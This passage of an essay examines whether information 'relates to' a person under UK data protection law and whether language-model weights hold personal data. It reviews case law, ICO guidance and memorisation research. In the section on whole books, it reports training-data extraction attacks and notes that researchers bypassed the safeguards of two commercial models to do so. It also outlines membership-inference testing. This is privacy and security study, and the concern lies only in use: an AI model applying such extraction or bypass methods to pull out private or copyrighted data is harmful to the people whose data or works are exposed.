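- In difficult cases a court can ask whether giving the person access would serve the purposes of the legislation, which include letting people check that an organisation is handling their data lawfully.

The judge treated the notions as "suggested indicators" because Auld LJ had offered them in answer to the very wide claim made by Durant's counsel, not as a full list of the ways information can relate to someone. Auld LJ did not, for instance, expressly mention the effect information has on a person. The judge added that the notion of focus could still fit the modern test if information can focus on a person through its purpose or effect as well as its content.

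This keeps the word "focus" but changes its function. Auld LJ used it to exclude information centred on a transaction in which the person had only figured. In *Ashley*, valuations of buildings related to a man because of how HMRC used them. The judge did not similarly try to fit biographical significance into the modern test, and it is hard to see how she could have, since a property valuation is not biographical in the ordinary sense.

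The valuations of the 32 properties were Ashley's personal data, for the same reason as in the Working Party's example. He had owned the properties, and their value directly affected his potential tax. Cornwell suggested that a person's home might be different from an investment, but the judge saw no reason why living in a property should matter. The property details HMRC used for the valuations were also likely to be his personal data.

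HMRC had also compared Ashley's properties with similar ones that he had no connection with. The judge found it difficult to see how the details or values of those properties, or HMRC's reasons for choosing them, could relate to him. She thought internal policy documents and HMRC's interpretation of its own powers were very unlikely to be his personal data. The UK GDPR did not give him a right, as such, to the reasoning behind the valuations, though parts of that material might still be his data if they were closely connected with information about him. She had not seen most of the documents, so her views on everything except the valuations were guidance that HMRC had to apply in a fresh review.

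The treatment of comparable properties is the least settled part of the ruling. The Working Party said information relates to a person when somebody uses it to evaluate them. HMRC used the comparable values to work out what Ashley owed, so on a literal reading they meet the purpose test, and they probably had some effect on the size of his bill. The judge's answer has to be that the link was too remote. This seems right, because otherwise a house price index or a tax statute would be the personal data of everyone whose tax was calculated with it. But the judge did not say exactly how many steps make a link too remote.

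The judge also followed *FF* and held that a controller must supply surrounding text where a person needs it to understand their data. An extract containing only Ashley's initials was unlikely to be enough. A person making a request may therefore receive some text that is not personal data, so the exact boundary of personal data matters a little less for access, though it matters as much as before for other duties such as security and limits on retention.

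Panopticon's *Does subject access have to be taxing?* describes the approach to personal data as "a relatively wide one, though not as broad as Mr. Ashley had sought". No appeal appears to have been reported as of early December 2026. Ashley returned to court in December 2025, saying that HMRC had not fully complied with the judge's order. In March 2026 the High Court refused HMRC's request for an earlier hearing on some of its objections and directed a single hearing for the whole application. That ruling was procedural and did not reconsider the test.

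Scotland's Sheriff Appeal Court applied the test in *East Dunbartonshire Council against “Paul Paton”* (2026). A primary school had assessed the risks to a girl whom another child was bullying. One version of the assessment form wrongly rated the risk to her emotional well-being as low instead of medium. Her father asked the council to correct it and later claimed compensation. The council replied that the rating was his daughter's personal data, not his.

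Appeal Sheriff O'Carroll held that it was both. The school had produced the rating partly to assure the father that staff were dealing with his concerns, and the same form recorded those concerns and asked the parents to help with the safety measures. He relied on *Nowak* and on the passage in *Ashley* about linked information. His opinion does not mention *Durant*. The father would probably have lost under that test, because the rating described his daughter's situation and she was its focus. The appeal sheriff stressed that the circumstances were unusual, so the decision does not mean that every school record about a child is also a parent's data.

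### The authority of a ruling on a repealed Act

A High Court judge must normally follow the Court of Appeal on a point of law, but a ruling on what an Act means concerns the wording of that Act. If Parliament repeals the Act, the ruling still applies to disputes about what happened while the Act was in force. A judge applying the new legislation has to decide whether its wording is close enough to the old Act's for the ruling to apply.

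In *Ashley* the judge concluded that *Durant* did not bind her because the 1998 Act defined personal data in different words, and because the Court of Appeal had based its narrow reading partly on that Act's mention of opinions and intentions, which the current definition lacks.

These reasons are sound but not overwhelming. The phrase "relates to" has hardly changed, and Auld LJ based his reading mainly on the purpose of the access right. Courts also had to interpret the 1998 Act consistently with the 1995 Directive, whose definition the judge considered materially the same as the current one. *Nowak* is the stronger reason because the Court of Justice, which had final authority over the Directive's meaning, gave "relates" a wider meaning in 2017 than Auld LJ had. After that, an English judge would have found it difficult to apply Auld LJ's narrow reading even in a case under the 1998 Act.

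Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, only EU rulings made before the end of 2020 bind the High Court, and none bind the Court of Appeal. *Nowak* predates the cut-off, but it interpreted the Directive, so the judge in *Ashley* thought it might not strictly bind her on the UK GDPR. She followed it because she considered it correct, and she followed *FF*, which came after the cut-off, because she found it persuasive.

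The Court of Appeal has more freedom, and it used that freedom in February 2026 when it ruled on identifiability in the regulator's dispute with Currys. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the court drew support from a post-Brexit judgment of the EU Court of Justice. The Currys case fell under the 1998 Act, but another law firm, HSF Kramer, expects the reasoning to apply to current incidents because the court linked its decision to the UK GDPR. Rulings on an Act can therefore remain relevant after its repeal.

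The Court of Appeal could still choose a narrower test than *Nowak*, and *Ashley* does not bind it. This seems unlikely, because the court would have to depart from an approach that the High Court and the regulator both accept, in favour of a reading that its own judges had already begun to limit in *Edem*.

### What the regulator now says

The ICO's *What is the meaning of 'relates to'?* uses content, purpose and impact as its main headings. The word "biographical" survives under content, where the guidance adds that data can also qualify by being "biographically significant" or by focusing on a particular person, though neither is required.

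In most of the examples, whether information is personal data depends on how it is used. A biscuit factory's records of how a machine is running are unlikely to be personal data if the factory uses them only to check the machine's efficiency. If it uses them to monitor the operator, whose bonus depends on productivity, they are the operator's personal data. A lawyer's emails to a client contain the lawyer's name and place of work, which are the lawyer's personal data, but the advice in them is not. The advice becomes the lawyer's personal data if somebody complains about it and an investigator uses the emails to assess the lawyer's work.

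This also answers the criticism that Pounder made with his washing machine example. The customer's complaint may focus on the machine, but if the company uses its record of the complaint to decide whether to refund the customer, the relevant parts of that record relate to the customer.

The ICO's guidance goes further than the cases in one respect. It treats data about an object as likely to be personal data if the organisation does not use it to learn about an individual "but could". The Working Party referred to information that somebody uses, or is *likely* to use, to learn about an individual. Almost any record about an object could reveal something about its owner, so very little would fall outside the definition if an organisation took the ICO's wording literally. *Ashley*, which excludes tenuous links, is a better guide on this point.

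The ICO also says that inaccurate information can relate to a person. In its example, a landlord receives a complaint about a man with glasses on the ground floor and records it against John, who lives there. The culprit was William, who lives on the top floor. The record is wrong but is still John's personal data, and the ICO considers it William's as well. A complaint about a tenant with a dachshund relates to nobody if none of the tenants has a dog.

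The ICO still uses both notions, biographical significance and focus, in its decisions. Its *Decision notice* (2026) from June concerned a West Lindsey councillor who was behind with council tax. The notice lists five ways in which information can relate to a person: being about them, being linked to them, having biographical significance for them, informing decisions that affect them, or having them as its main focus. The Commissioner decided that the amount owed related to the councillor because it revealed something about their personal finances, and did not discuss either notion further. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Steven Armstrong v The Information Commissioner* (2026), the Commissioner argued that information was the requester's own personal data partly because it had him "as its focus". In 2003 the FSA had used the same idea to keep information out of the definition of personal data.

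### Deciding whether information relates to someone

The authorities suggest the following order of questions for a case in late 2026. These questions cover only the "relating to" requirement, and whether the person is identifiable is a separate question.

1. What is the particular piece of information? It may be a sentence, a figure or an entry in a table. The reason why somebody compiled the whole file does not decide the matter.
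2. Is it obviously about a person or their activities? If so, it relates to them, and there is no need to consider the notions. Names with job titles, medical records and appraisals all belong here.
3. If not, does anybody use it, or are they likely to use it, to evaluate the person or decide how to treat them?
4. Is its use likely to affect the person's rights or interests, even slightly? A yes to this question or the previous one is enough, unless the link is remote.
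5. If the answer is still unclear, is the information biographically significant, or is the person its focus? A yes to either is a good reason to conclude that it relates to them. A no to both is only weak evidence that it doesn't, and the information may still qualify if it is closely bound up with other data about the person.
6. If doubt remains, would treating it as personal data help the person check that the organisation is handling their data lawfully?

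Suppose Helen Marsh's dental practice keeps minutes of a meeting about its broken lift. The entry recording her attendance is her personal data at the second question, as the names were in *Edem*. The engineer's quotation for the repair is not her personal data on any of the questions. The minutes also record that the staff on duty waited forty minutes for the engineer, and a rota shows that she was one of them. The notions of biographical significance and focus are useful for the sentence about the wait. It contains very little about her life and its focus is the engineer's lateness, so if nobody is likely to use it in dealing with her, the practice could reasonably decide that it does not relate to her. If she claims overtime for the wait and the manager uses the minutes to decide her claim, the sentence relates to her even though its focus has not changed.

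## What trained weights hold about individual people

The questions at the end of the last section apply to a particular piece of information, such as a sentence or a figure. A file of weights has no sentences to pick out, so anyone who wants to ask those questions about it needs to know what information about people it contains. Training on the staff page that lists Helen Marsh as a dental nurse could leave four different things in the weights:

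- Verbatim memorisation: given the first lines of the page, the model continues with the exact words that follow.
- A recallable fact: the model can give her job in reply to questions worded in various ways, whether or not it can reproduce the page.
- A statistical trace: the model finds the page slightly more predictable than similar pages that were not in its training data. Someone who already has the page can use this to work out that the developer trained on it, but can't get the contents from it.
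- A general pattern, such as "nurse" often following "dental", which concerns nobody in particular.

### Memorised or merely predictable

Getting a model to produce a real quotation does not prove that the model memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They found another that made it produce a line of similar length by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, who said it in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

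Their solution is to compare each passage with similar passages that the model has never seen. They first calculate the probability that the model, given the preceding text, will generate the whole passage. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, so it falls quickly with length. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, the model will generate the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. They do the same for the unseen passages, and count a passage as memorised only if it is more probable than nearly all of them. The cut-off depends on how many false positives they are willing to accept.

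They tried this on OLMo 2 32B, whose developers published its training data. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the data ended, and prompted the model with 50 tokens of each. The model's most probable continuation matched the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.84% of those it had not. Ordinary prediction could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. When they compared the next 50 tokens instead, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Long exact matches are thus good evidence of memorisation, but they were rare even for Wikipedia, which many other websites copy.

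A high score is evidence that the weights hold a passage, but a low score doesn't show that the passage is absent, because the model may have retained it in a form that this particular prompt does not bring out.

### Whole books

Models retain far more of some famous books. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a recent book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have been trained on. After removing the new book's quotations from earlier works, they found that the model gave passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any passage in the new book.

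Much less of the novel would appear in an output. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable passages that counted as memorised had a p of around 10⁻²¹ and would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for the same chance. The model memorised effectively none of *Killer Instinct*, another book from the training data.

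Those experiments used a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested how much of the first Harry Potter book four commercial services would reproduce in long, nearly exact stretches. In tests run in August and September 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini or Grok. Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between services, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Across the eleven in-copyright books they tried, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

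*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found the same unevenness in an earlier survey of 200 books and 14 downloadable models. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book.

This research began with smaller finds that did involve private details. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) reports that Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of exact passages from GPT-2 in 2021, some with names and contact information. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. That range is little help in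 predicting whether a model will memorise any one page, and a dental practice's staff page has far fewer copies online than Harry Potter.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

Exact recall was rare in the most careful test of contact details. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the public training data of three models. They gave each model the 100 tokens preceding an email address or phone number in the original document. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

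Most of these successes came from prompts that contained much of the answer. The text before an email address often contained the person's name and organisation, and the text before a phone number sometimes contained a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers excluded prompts with strong hints, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language. When they replaced the original text with their own prompts containing personal details such as the name, the model gave the right email address 0.06% of the time and the right phone number less than 0.01% of the time.

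Luo and colleagues conclude that hints explain previously reported leaks better than memorisation does. This goes slightly too far, because their method excludes guessable addresses, such as those of the form firstname.lastname, even if the model has also memorised them. The models they tested were also small and old by current standards. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any count of "leaked" email addresses that doesn't account for how guessable they were.

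Phone numbers seem particularly hard for models to retain. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters and found that they repeated phone numbers much less often than the details they repeated most, and that the larger models did no better with them. This is unsurprising, since the digits follow no pattern that a model could learn from other numbers. Specifying ten arbitrary digits takes about 33 bits, equivalent to the answers to 33 yes-or-no questions.

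### How much the weights can hold

A model can store only a limited number of such bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training models on random tokens. Random data contains no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so held 11 bits, which made each 64-token sequence 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many bits it would still take to write out the data with the model's help, and subtracted this from the total to find how much the model had memorised.

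The amount memorised rose as the training data grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models in this experiment were tiny, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Storing each weight at twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra space in the file went unused.

Other methods give figures lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 for models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 with random data and a different set-up. So 3.6 is best treated as a generous estimate for a large model trained on ordinary text.

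Take a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, a combination that Morris and colleagues mention as typical of recent practice. The capacity works out as follows:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

This is one bit for about every 520 tokens, roughly the length of a short web page. Helen Marsh's date of birth takes about 15 bits to specify if only the century is known. That is the average capacity available for nearly 8,000 tokens of training data, and the same capacity must also cover grammar, arithmetic and everything else. The model therefore cannot have kept more than a tiny fraction of the detail in its training data.

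However, a model need not divide its capacity equally, so the average is a poor guide to how much it holds about any particular person. One per cent of 28.8 billion bits could hold 100 bits on each of about 2.9 million people. The calculation shows that the weights cannot contain everything the developer collected, but they could still hold a good deal of information about many people.

### Why repetition matters

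Training reduces the model's total error over all the training text, so it favours facts that are repeated. Retaining a 15-bit fact that occurs once reduces that error by at most 15 bits, whereas retaining one that occurs a thousand times can reduce it by 15,000. Each occurrence of the same statement also adjusts the weights in a similar direction, while the millions of unrelated passages that follow may undo the adjustment from a single occurrence.

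Distinctive wording can also make a model more likely to memorise a passage. Storing a sentence the model could already predict does little to improve its predictions, while an unusual string provides a clear cue that few other passages share. KC and colleagues list rare or unique sequences, along with duplicated ones, among the factors that increase measured memorisation. But text about a rarely mentioned person is not necessarily distinctive. Somebody called Helen Marsh shares both her names with many other people, and training on pages about them changes the same weights.

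The best experiment on how repetition affects recall is *Hubble* (2025), in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues added invented biographies to a large English corpus and trained models on it. Each biography had nine details, such as a birthday, a university and an email address, and appeared between 0 and 256 times. The researchers chose at random how often each one appeared, so they could attribute differences in recall to repetition.

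In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, could supply a missing detail from a biography with nearly 100% accuracy after only 16 repetitions, provided the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name. It also rose more slowly with repetition when the same biographies were in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. Accuracy depended on how often a biography appeared relative to the size of the corpus. If this held exactly at larger scales, 16 appearances in 100 billion tokens would be equivalent to 2,400 in 15 trillion. This is only a rough guide, because larger models need fewer repetitions.

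Timing also mattered. In smaller models, biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training were lost by the end, while those that appeared only in the last quarter survived better than those spread throughout. A single appearance can still have an effect, since one copy of a set of test questions raised the models' scores on three of the tests that the researchers added to the smaller corpus.

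So if Helen Marsh appears on one staff page, a large model probably cannot recall her job from her name alone. It is more likely to do so if directories, local news sites and a professional register all repeat the job, but these experiments do not show how many mentions a commercial model would need. The model may also retain one detail from a page and lose another, since Wei and colleagues found that occupations, email addresses and identification numbers were memorised differently.

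### Facts in other words

One page in the training data may give a private person's employer, another their address and a third the names of their relatives. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) points out that a model may learn these facts and output them even if it can't reproduce any one of the pages. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes what the model retains as an association between a person, a property and a value, such as "Helen Marsh, occupation, dental nurse".

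Varied wording can make a fact easier to recall. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on reworded versions of the biographies instead of identical copies, it answered questions that supplied only a name more accurately, at least for the biographies that appeared most often. Recall also depends on how the question is asked. The researchers added chat logs by users with invented personalities. The models were close to random at choosing the right personality from ten when given a username, but the best model chose the right username 34% of the time when given a personality, for chats that had appeared 64 times.

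Wei and colleagues knew what their models were trained on, but outside auditors of a commercial model do not, so they have to rely on its answers. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names, asking about 50 features such as birthplace, eye colour and employer. The models converged on a single answer much more consistently for the famous people. Several models gave dates of birth with a precision above 90%. A random guess at a full date of birth has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right, so these answers almost certainly came from the training data.

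The researchers then let 303 residents of the EU test GPT-4o on themselves. Each entered a full name and chose three features, and 45% of the model's top answers were correct. Eleven of the 50 features reached an accuracy of at least 60%:

| Feature | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Sex or gender | 94.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 82.9% |
| Native language | 77.8% |
| Eye colour | 74.3% |
| Hair colour | 74.1% |

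These figures are impressive for people with no public profile, but they are weak evidence that the weights hold facts about those people, because many of the features can be guessed. A first name usually indicates gender, a surname often suggests a native language, and a model that always answered "heterosexual" would be right about most people. Participants who thought their names revealed their national or cultural background reported 50.3% accuracy, against 28.4% for the others. If the model had been recalling individuals, it should have done better on people with rare names, but accuracy was 45.6% for rare names and 50.0% for common ones. Date of birth, which is very hard to guess, was among the features GPT-4o got wrong most often.

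Staufer and Morehouse reply that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes, which a model that always gave the most common answer would get wrong. Their method weakens this argument, because some of their prompts contained the first two letters of the true answer, mixed in with prompts that contained random pairs of letters. A prompt that ends in "bl" suggests blue eyes whoever the person is, and the random pairs always included a vowel, so "bl" could come only from the true answer. They adjusted for the model's answers about an unnamed person, but this may not have removed the hint completely.

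One result does point towards recall rather than guessing. Accuracy was 60.8% for features that participants had seen or put online, and 32.2% for the rest. But the details people put online may also be the easiest to guess.

In a later paper with other colleagues, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers accept that answers alone cannot settle the matter. They list four ways a model can reach a correct answer: it may have memorised a record, inferred the answer from cues in the prompt, combined indirect clues from its training data, or relied on what is true of most people. The output looks the same in each case. Wrong answers can be just as misleading, since some models confidently gave "ambidextrous" for people's handedness and "+1" for their phone numbers.

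Specific, private details would best separate recall from guesswork, but there is least evidence about them. Fewer than 3% of participants asked about their phone number or a medical condition, although people in an earlier survey had said these worried them most.

### Traces of a record

A model that cannot reproduce a record may still show signs of having been trained on it. The usual test, called membership inference, compares the model's error on the record with its error on similar records that were not in the training data. An unusually low error suggests that the training data included the record. Whoever runs the test must already have the record, so at most they learn whether the model was trained on it.

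Learning that a model was trained on someone's record can reveal something about that person. KC and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a hospital's data, where it reveals that the person was a patient. It reveals much less if the training data is a large part of the public web.

Morris and colleagues found that such traces can remain even when no training passages can be extracted. On some small models from which they could extract none, the test scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The trace fades as the training data grows. Morris and colleagues predict that the test will do no better than chance on an average passage once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model in the capacity example trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter. Luo and colleagues likewise got results close to chance when they tried eight versions of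 the test on passages containing email addresses.

Both findings concern averages. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the test worked better the more often a text had appeared in the training data. A model could therefore hold a detectable trace of someone whose details are all over the web, even if it holds none of most people.

### Where a fact is stored

The weights have no separate entry for Helen Marsh's job that someone could delete like a row in a database. A typical model uses almost all its weights for every token it predicts, so a fact usually depends on a great many weights, each of which has other functions.

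Some facts are nevertheless localised enough for researchers to change them without disrupting everything else in the model. Nolte and colleagues tried this on GPT-J 6B with MEMIT, a method that alters selected weights to change the model's answer to a chosen question. They targeted the name of the US president. After the edit, the model gave the new name, and its answer to an unrelated question stayed the same.

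But when they asked a related question whose answer depended on who was president, the model still gave the old answer. The experiment does not show whether the edit missed part of what the model had retained or the model had learned the related answer separately. Changing an answer also does not prove that the altered weights contained the original fact, since changing weights elsewhere in the calculation could produce a new answer too. A president's name appears very often in the training data, so the result may not apply to a dental nurse.

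Editing also requires the researcher to specify in advance which fact to change. It does not list everything the weights hold about Helen Marsh, and no published method appears to. To find out whether a model has retained something about her, a researcher has to run it on text about her and examine its answers or the probabilities it assigns, so anything nobody tests for stays undiscovered.

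## The test applied to weights

Whether model weights relate to Helen Marsh depends on whether one examines a single weight, the whole file, or the information about her that someone can recover from the file. Some of the disagreement about weights comes from people examining different things.

### One weight, the whole file, or information about one person

A single weight is a number such as 0.0137. Training on the staff page that lists Helen Marsh may have altered it very slightly, but so did training on recipes, football reports and computer code. The number is not biographical, she is not its focus, and it can't affect her privacy. It also fails the later test of content, purpose or effect, because training on billions of other passages has adjusted the same number and its link with her is extremely tenuous. But this settles very little about the weights taken together, since a digital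 photograph is about the person in it even though no single byte is.

*Aven*, the case about the Steele dossier, offers some support for testing weights one at a time. Mr Justice Warby read the memorandum in that case as a whole, but he accepted, in a passage the High Court later quoted in *Ashley*, that data sets "of a more abstract or more granular kind" might call for an assessment of each element in isolation. Few data sets are more granular than a file of weights. However, he said it is always necessary to identify the proper context for an item of data. Unlike an entry in a table of blood pressure readings, a weight has no meaning by itself, because it affects the output only in combination with other weights. Its proper context is therefore the rest of the calculation.

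Examining the whole file causes the opposite problem. Someone asked what its eight billion numbers are about, taken together, would probably say language, or everything. On that view, the file contains nobody's personal data, however much of their life the model can recount. But if the whole file relates to everyone about whom it retains something, then all of it is Helen Marsh's personal data, including whatever it retains about the prime minister, and she could ask for a copy of the whole file.

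Auld LJ distinguished information, to which people have a right, from the documents that contain it, and this distinction avoids both results. The Court of Appeal remarked that the FSA had given Durant more than the Act required when it copied whole documents from its computers. On this reasoning, the file of weights corresponds to the document, and the test applies to the information about a particular person that someone can recover from it. *Ashley* supports the same approach under the UK GDPR, because the judge assessed particular pieces of information rather than the whole exercise that produced them.

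This unit needs a limit because some of what a model outputs about a person comes from the prompt. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to spell-check a CV. The output is full of personal data, but the weights need not have contained any of it. Other outputs come from general patterns, as when a model infers someone's native language from their surname.

The research on memorisation suggests a way to isolate what the weights themselves contribute. Let p be the probability that the model gives the true answer to a question about Helen Marsh, and let q be the probability that an otherwise identical model, whose developer never trained it on any text about her, would give the same answer. The weights then supply this much information about her:

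log₂(p ÷ q) bits

If the model answers "dental nurse" 40% of the time and the other model would do so 1% of the time, the result is log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. If the prompt contains the answer, or the answer follows from her name, the two probabilities are about equal and the result is close to zero.

Nobody will train a second model to answer a subject access request, so q would have to be estimated, perhaps from the model's answers to the same question about similar names. The number of bits doesn't decide the legal question. Which of two brothers went to prison is only one bit of information, but it is plainly about both of them. The calculation does show, however, that "the information about her in the weights" can have a definite meaning even though nobody can locate it in the file.

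A statistical trace can also be information about a person, as when it reveals that a hospital trained a model on their records.

### A head of government, a doctor and an objector

Suppose a developer trains a large model on much of the public web, including pages that mention three people. The first is a head of government, who appears on millions of pages. The second is a doctor whose name, specialty, surgery and direct telephone number appear in dozens of web directories. The third is a man who once spoke against his neighbour's extension at a council planning meeting, and whose name appears only in the minutes.

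Because memorisation depends heavily on repetition, the model almost certainly retains the head of government's date of birth and career. It may well retain the doctor's specialty and town, although models are poor at retaining telephone numbers. It probably retains nothing about the objector, in which case there is no data about him to test. To compare the tests, this section assumes that the model has retained something about all three.

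Under *Durant*, the head of government's birthplace and career are biographical in a significant sense and have her as their focus. Whether they affect her privacy is less clear, because they are already public. Auld LJ and Buxton LJ both gave information about people's work and hobbies as examples of personal data, so they can't have meant that only secrets count. But a literal requirement that information affect privacy would have an odd result for weights. It would tend to exclude the facts a model retains best, because training favours facts that appear often on the web, and those are the least private.

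The notions also exclude some of what the model retains in connection with her. For example, the fact that her government raised fuel duty in March is about taxation, and she merely "figured" in it, to use Auld LJ's word.

The doctor's telephone number has the doctor as its focus if it is a direct line rather than the surgery's switchboard. It then passes on the looser reading of *Durant*, under which either focus or biographical significance is enough. The objector is in much the same position as Durant. The minutes mention him, but their focus is an extension, and speaking at a public meeting is arguably an event with no personal connotations. What the weights retain about him would probably fail on both focus and biographical significance.

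The later test of content, purpose or effect clearly changes the result only for the objector. The head of government's career is about her, and as Nolte and colleagues point out, personal data is still personal data after somebody publishes it. The doctor's name and number, together with the job, are obviously about the doctor. The statement that the objector opposed the extension is about something he did and a view he expressed, so its content links it to him even if nobody's privacy is at stake.

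| Information, if the weights hold it | Biographical significance | Focus | Effect on privacy | Content, purpose or effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head of government's birthplace and career | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, by content |
| Doctor's direct telephone number | No | Yes | Slight | Yes, by content |
| Objector's opposition to the extension | Probably not | No | Slight | Yes, by content |

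Purpose and effect add little for these three while the file is on the developer's computers, because the developer keeps it to generate text, not to evaluate a doctor. That could change if a letting agency downloaded the model and used it to vet applicants by name. Anything the agency learned about the objector would then also relate to him through its purpose, and probably through its effect.

The *Durant* and *Nowak* tests therefore differ most for people whose details the weights are least likely to hold. For most people, the result will depend more on what the model has memorised about them than on which test a court applies.

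The main exception is information about things and events that appears often on the web. Suppose dozens of news sites report that a small block of flats has dangerous cladding, and a model retains this information. Under *Durant* the focus is the building, so it is nobody's personal data. Under the later test the information probably relates to the flats' owners, much as the flooding records did in *Surrey Searches*, because it affects whether they can sell or insure their homes. Whether anyone can identify the owners is a separate question.

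### The argument that weights relate to nobody

People who think that weights do not relate to anyone usually start with the file's contents and purpose. The file consists of regularities in language and does not focus on anyone's life. Developers make it to predict text, and they do not keep it to learn about any particular person.

Two European regulators have made similar arguments, according to Nolte and colleagues. The Danish regulator compared language models to statistical reports, which are not personal data if they contain only conclusions and aggregated figures. The Hamburg regulator said that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations, and that a model learns only correlations between tokens.

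The best legal support for this view is *YS*, the Dutch residence permit case. The Advocate General accepted that personal data "may very well be inputs in the process" of legal analysis, but she did not think this made the analysis itself personal data. Training similarly takes in facts about people and produces, for the most part, a general method of continuing text. Helen Marsh also cannot read the weights, check them for mistakes and ask the developer to correct them, just as the applicants in *YS* could not correct an explanation of the law.

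Auld LJ's reasoning in *Durant* also supports this view. He thought that the Act focused on readily accessible information, and that in most cases only information that names or directly refers to a person would therefore qualify, which the weights do not do.

The test should be applied to individual pieces of information in the file, not to the file as a whole, although most of the above is correct as a description of the whole file. A file on a bank's systems and controls is about the bank, but a sentence in it describing a customer as unreliable is still about the customer.

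The Danish comparison with statistical reports has the same weakness. A report on the average pay of dental nurses doesn't show what Helen Marsh earns, but a model that has memorised her pay may reveal it to anyone who asks. Nolte and colleagues similarly reply that a user can query a model, but not a report, with a person's name. Their reply applies only to what the model has memorised. The comparison seems fair for the rest of the file, which is nearly all of it.

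*YS* also gives less support than it appears to. The Court of Justice excluded the reasoning in the case officer's analysis, but held that any personal data contained in the analysis was still personal data. If the weights are like the analysis, the facts they have memorised are like the personal data inside it. In *Ashley*, the judge also saw force in Lord Justice Lewison's view that *YS* was decided on whether the applicants were identifiable, or was at least heavily influenced by that question. If that view is right, *YS* is a weak authority on the meaning of "relating to".

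The point about correction is no stronger, because after *Nowak*, access can serve the law's purposes even if the person has nothing to correct. Helen Marsh might want to know whether a developer holds information about her so that she can object.

Auld LJ's remark about accessibility was a practical observation about "most cases", and he added that ready accessibility was not "the starting point". The 1998 Act never required computer files to have an orderly structure, and the UK GDPR also covers automated processing without requiring a filing system.

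This also answers an argument someone might draw from KC and colleagues, who point out that a model need not retain a fact as a "discrete, addressable record". They make this point to explain why access, correction and erasure are difficult, but still regard memorisation as processing that needs a legal justification.

A more general worry is that a wide definition would place too heavy a burden on developers. Counsel for HMRC raised the same worry about controllers in *Ashley*. The burden is a reasonable consideration in a doubtful case, but it doesn't change whether a statement is about somebody's job or about language.

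### The argument that they relate to some people

The opposing argument, that weights can be personal data, requires only that some of the information in a language model is about people, not that the whole model is a file about them.

Encoding does not change what information is about. A developer could put the doctor's directory entry into Morse code, encrypt it or compress it, and it would still be about the doctor. Nolte and colleagues compare training to compressing data into a ZIP file, which saves space but preserves the essential details. The comparison holds for the doctor's specialty, if the model has memorised it, but not for everything the developer collected. A standard program restores everything in a ZIP file exactly, whereas a model can reproduce only a small part of its training data, and only in response to suitable prompts.

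The size of the file doesn't matter either. Each line of a telephone directory is about a subscriber, even though no single person is the focus of the directory. The lines would still be about subscribers if the directory had a million pages or were bound together with a grammar textbook.

The best reply to this is that a model, unlike a directory, contains no entries, only a tendency to produce certain words. That difference matters when the tendency is extremely weak. Researchers have counted some passages as memorised even though the model was so unlikely to generate them that nobody would ever see it do so. But if a model gives the doctor's specialty correctly 99 times out of 100, the difference has no practical effect, because anyone who wants the information can get it by asking. Cases between these extremes are a matter of degree. Whether a tendency is too weak to matter depends on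 how likely anyone is to extract the information, and that likelihood is relevant mainly to whether the person is identifiable.

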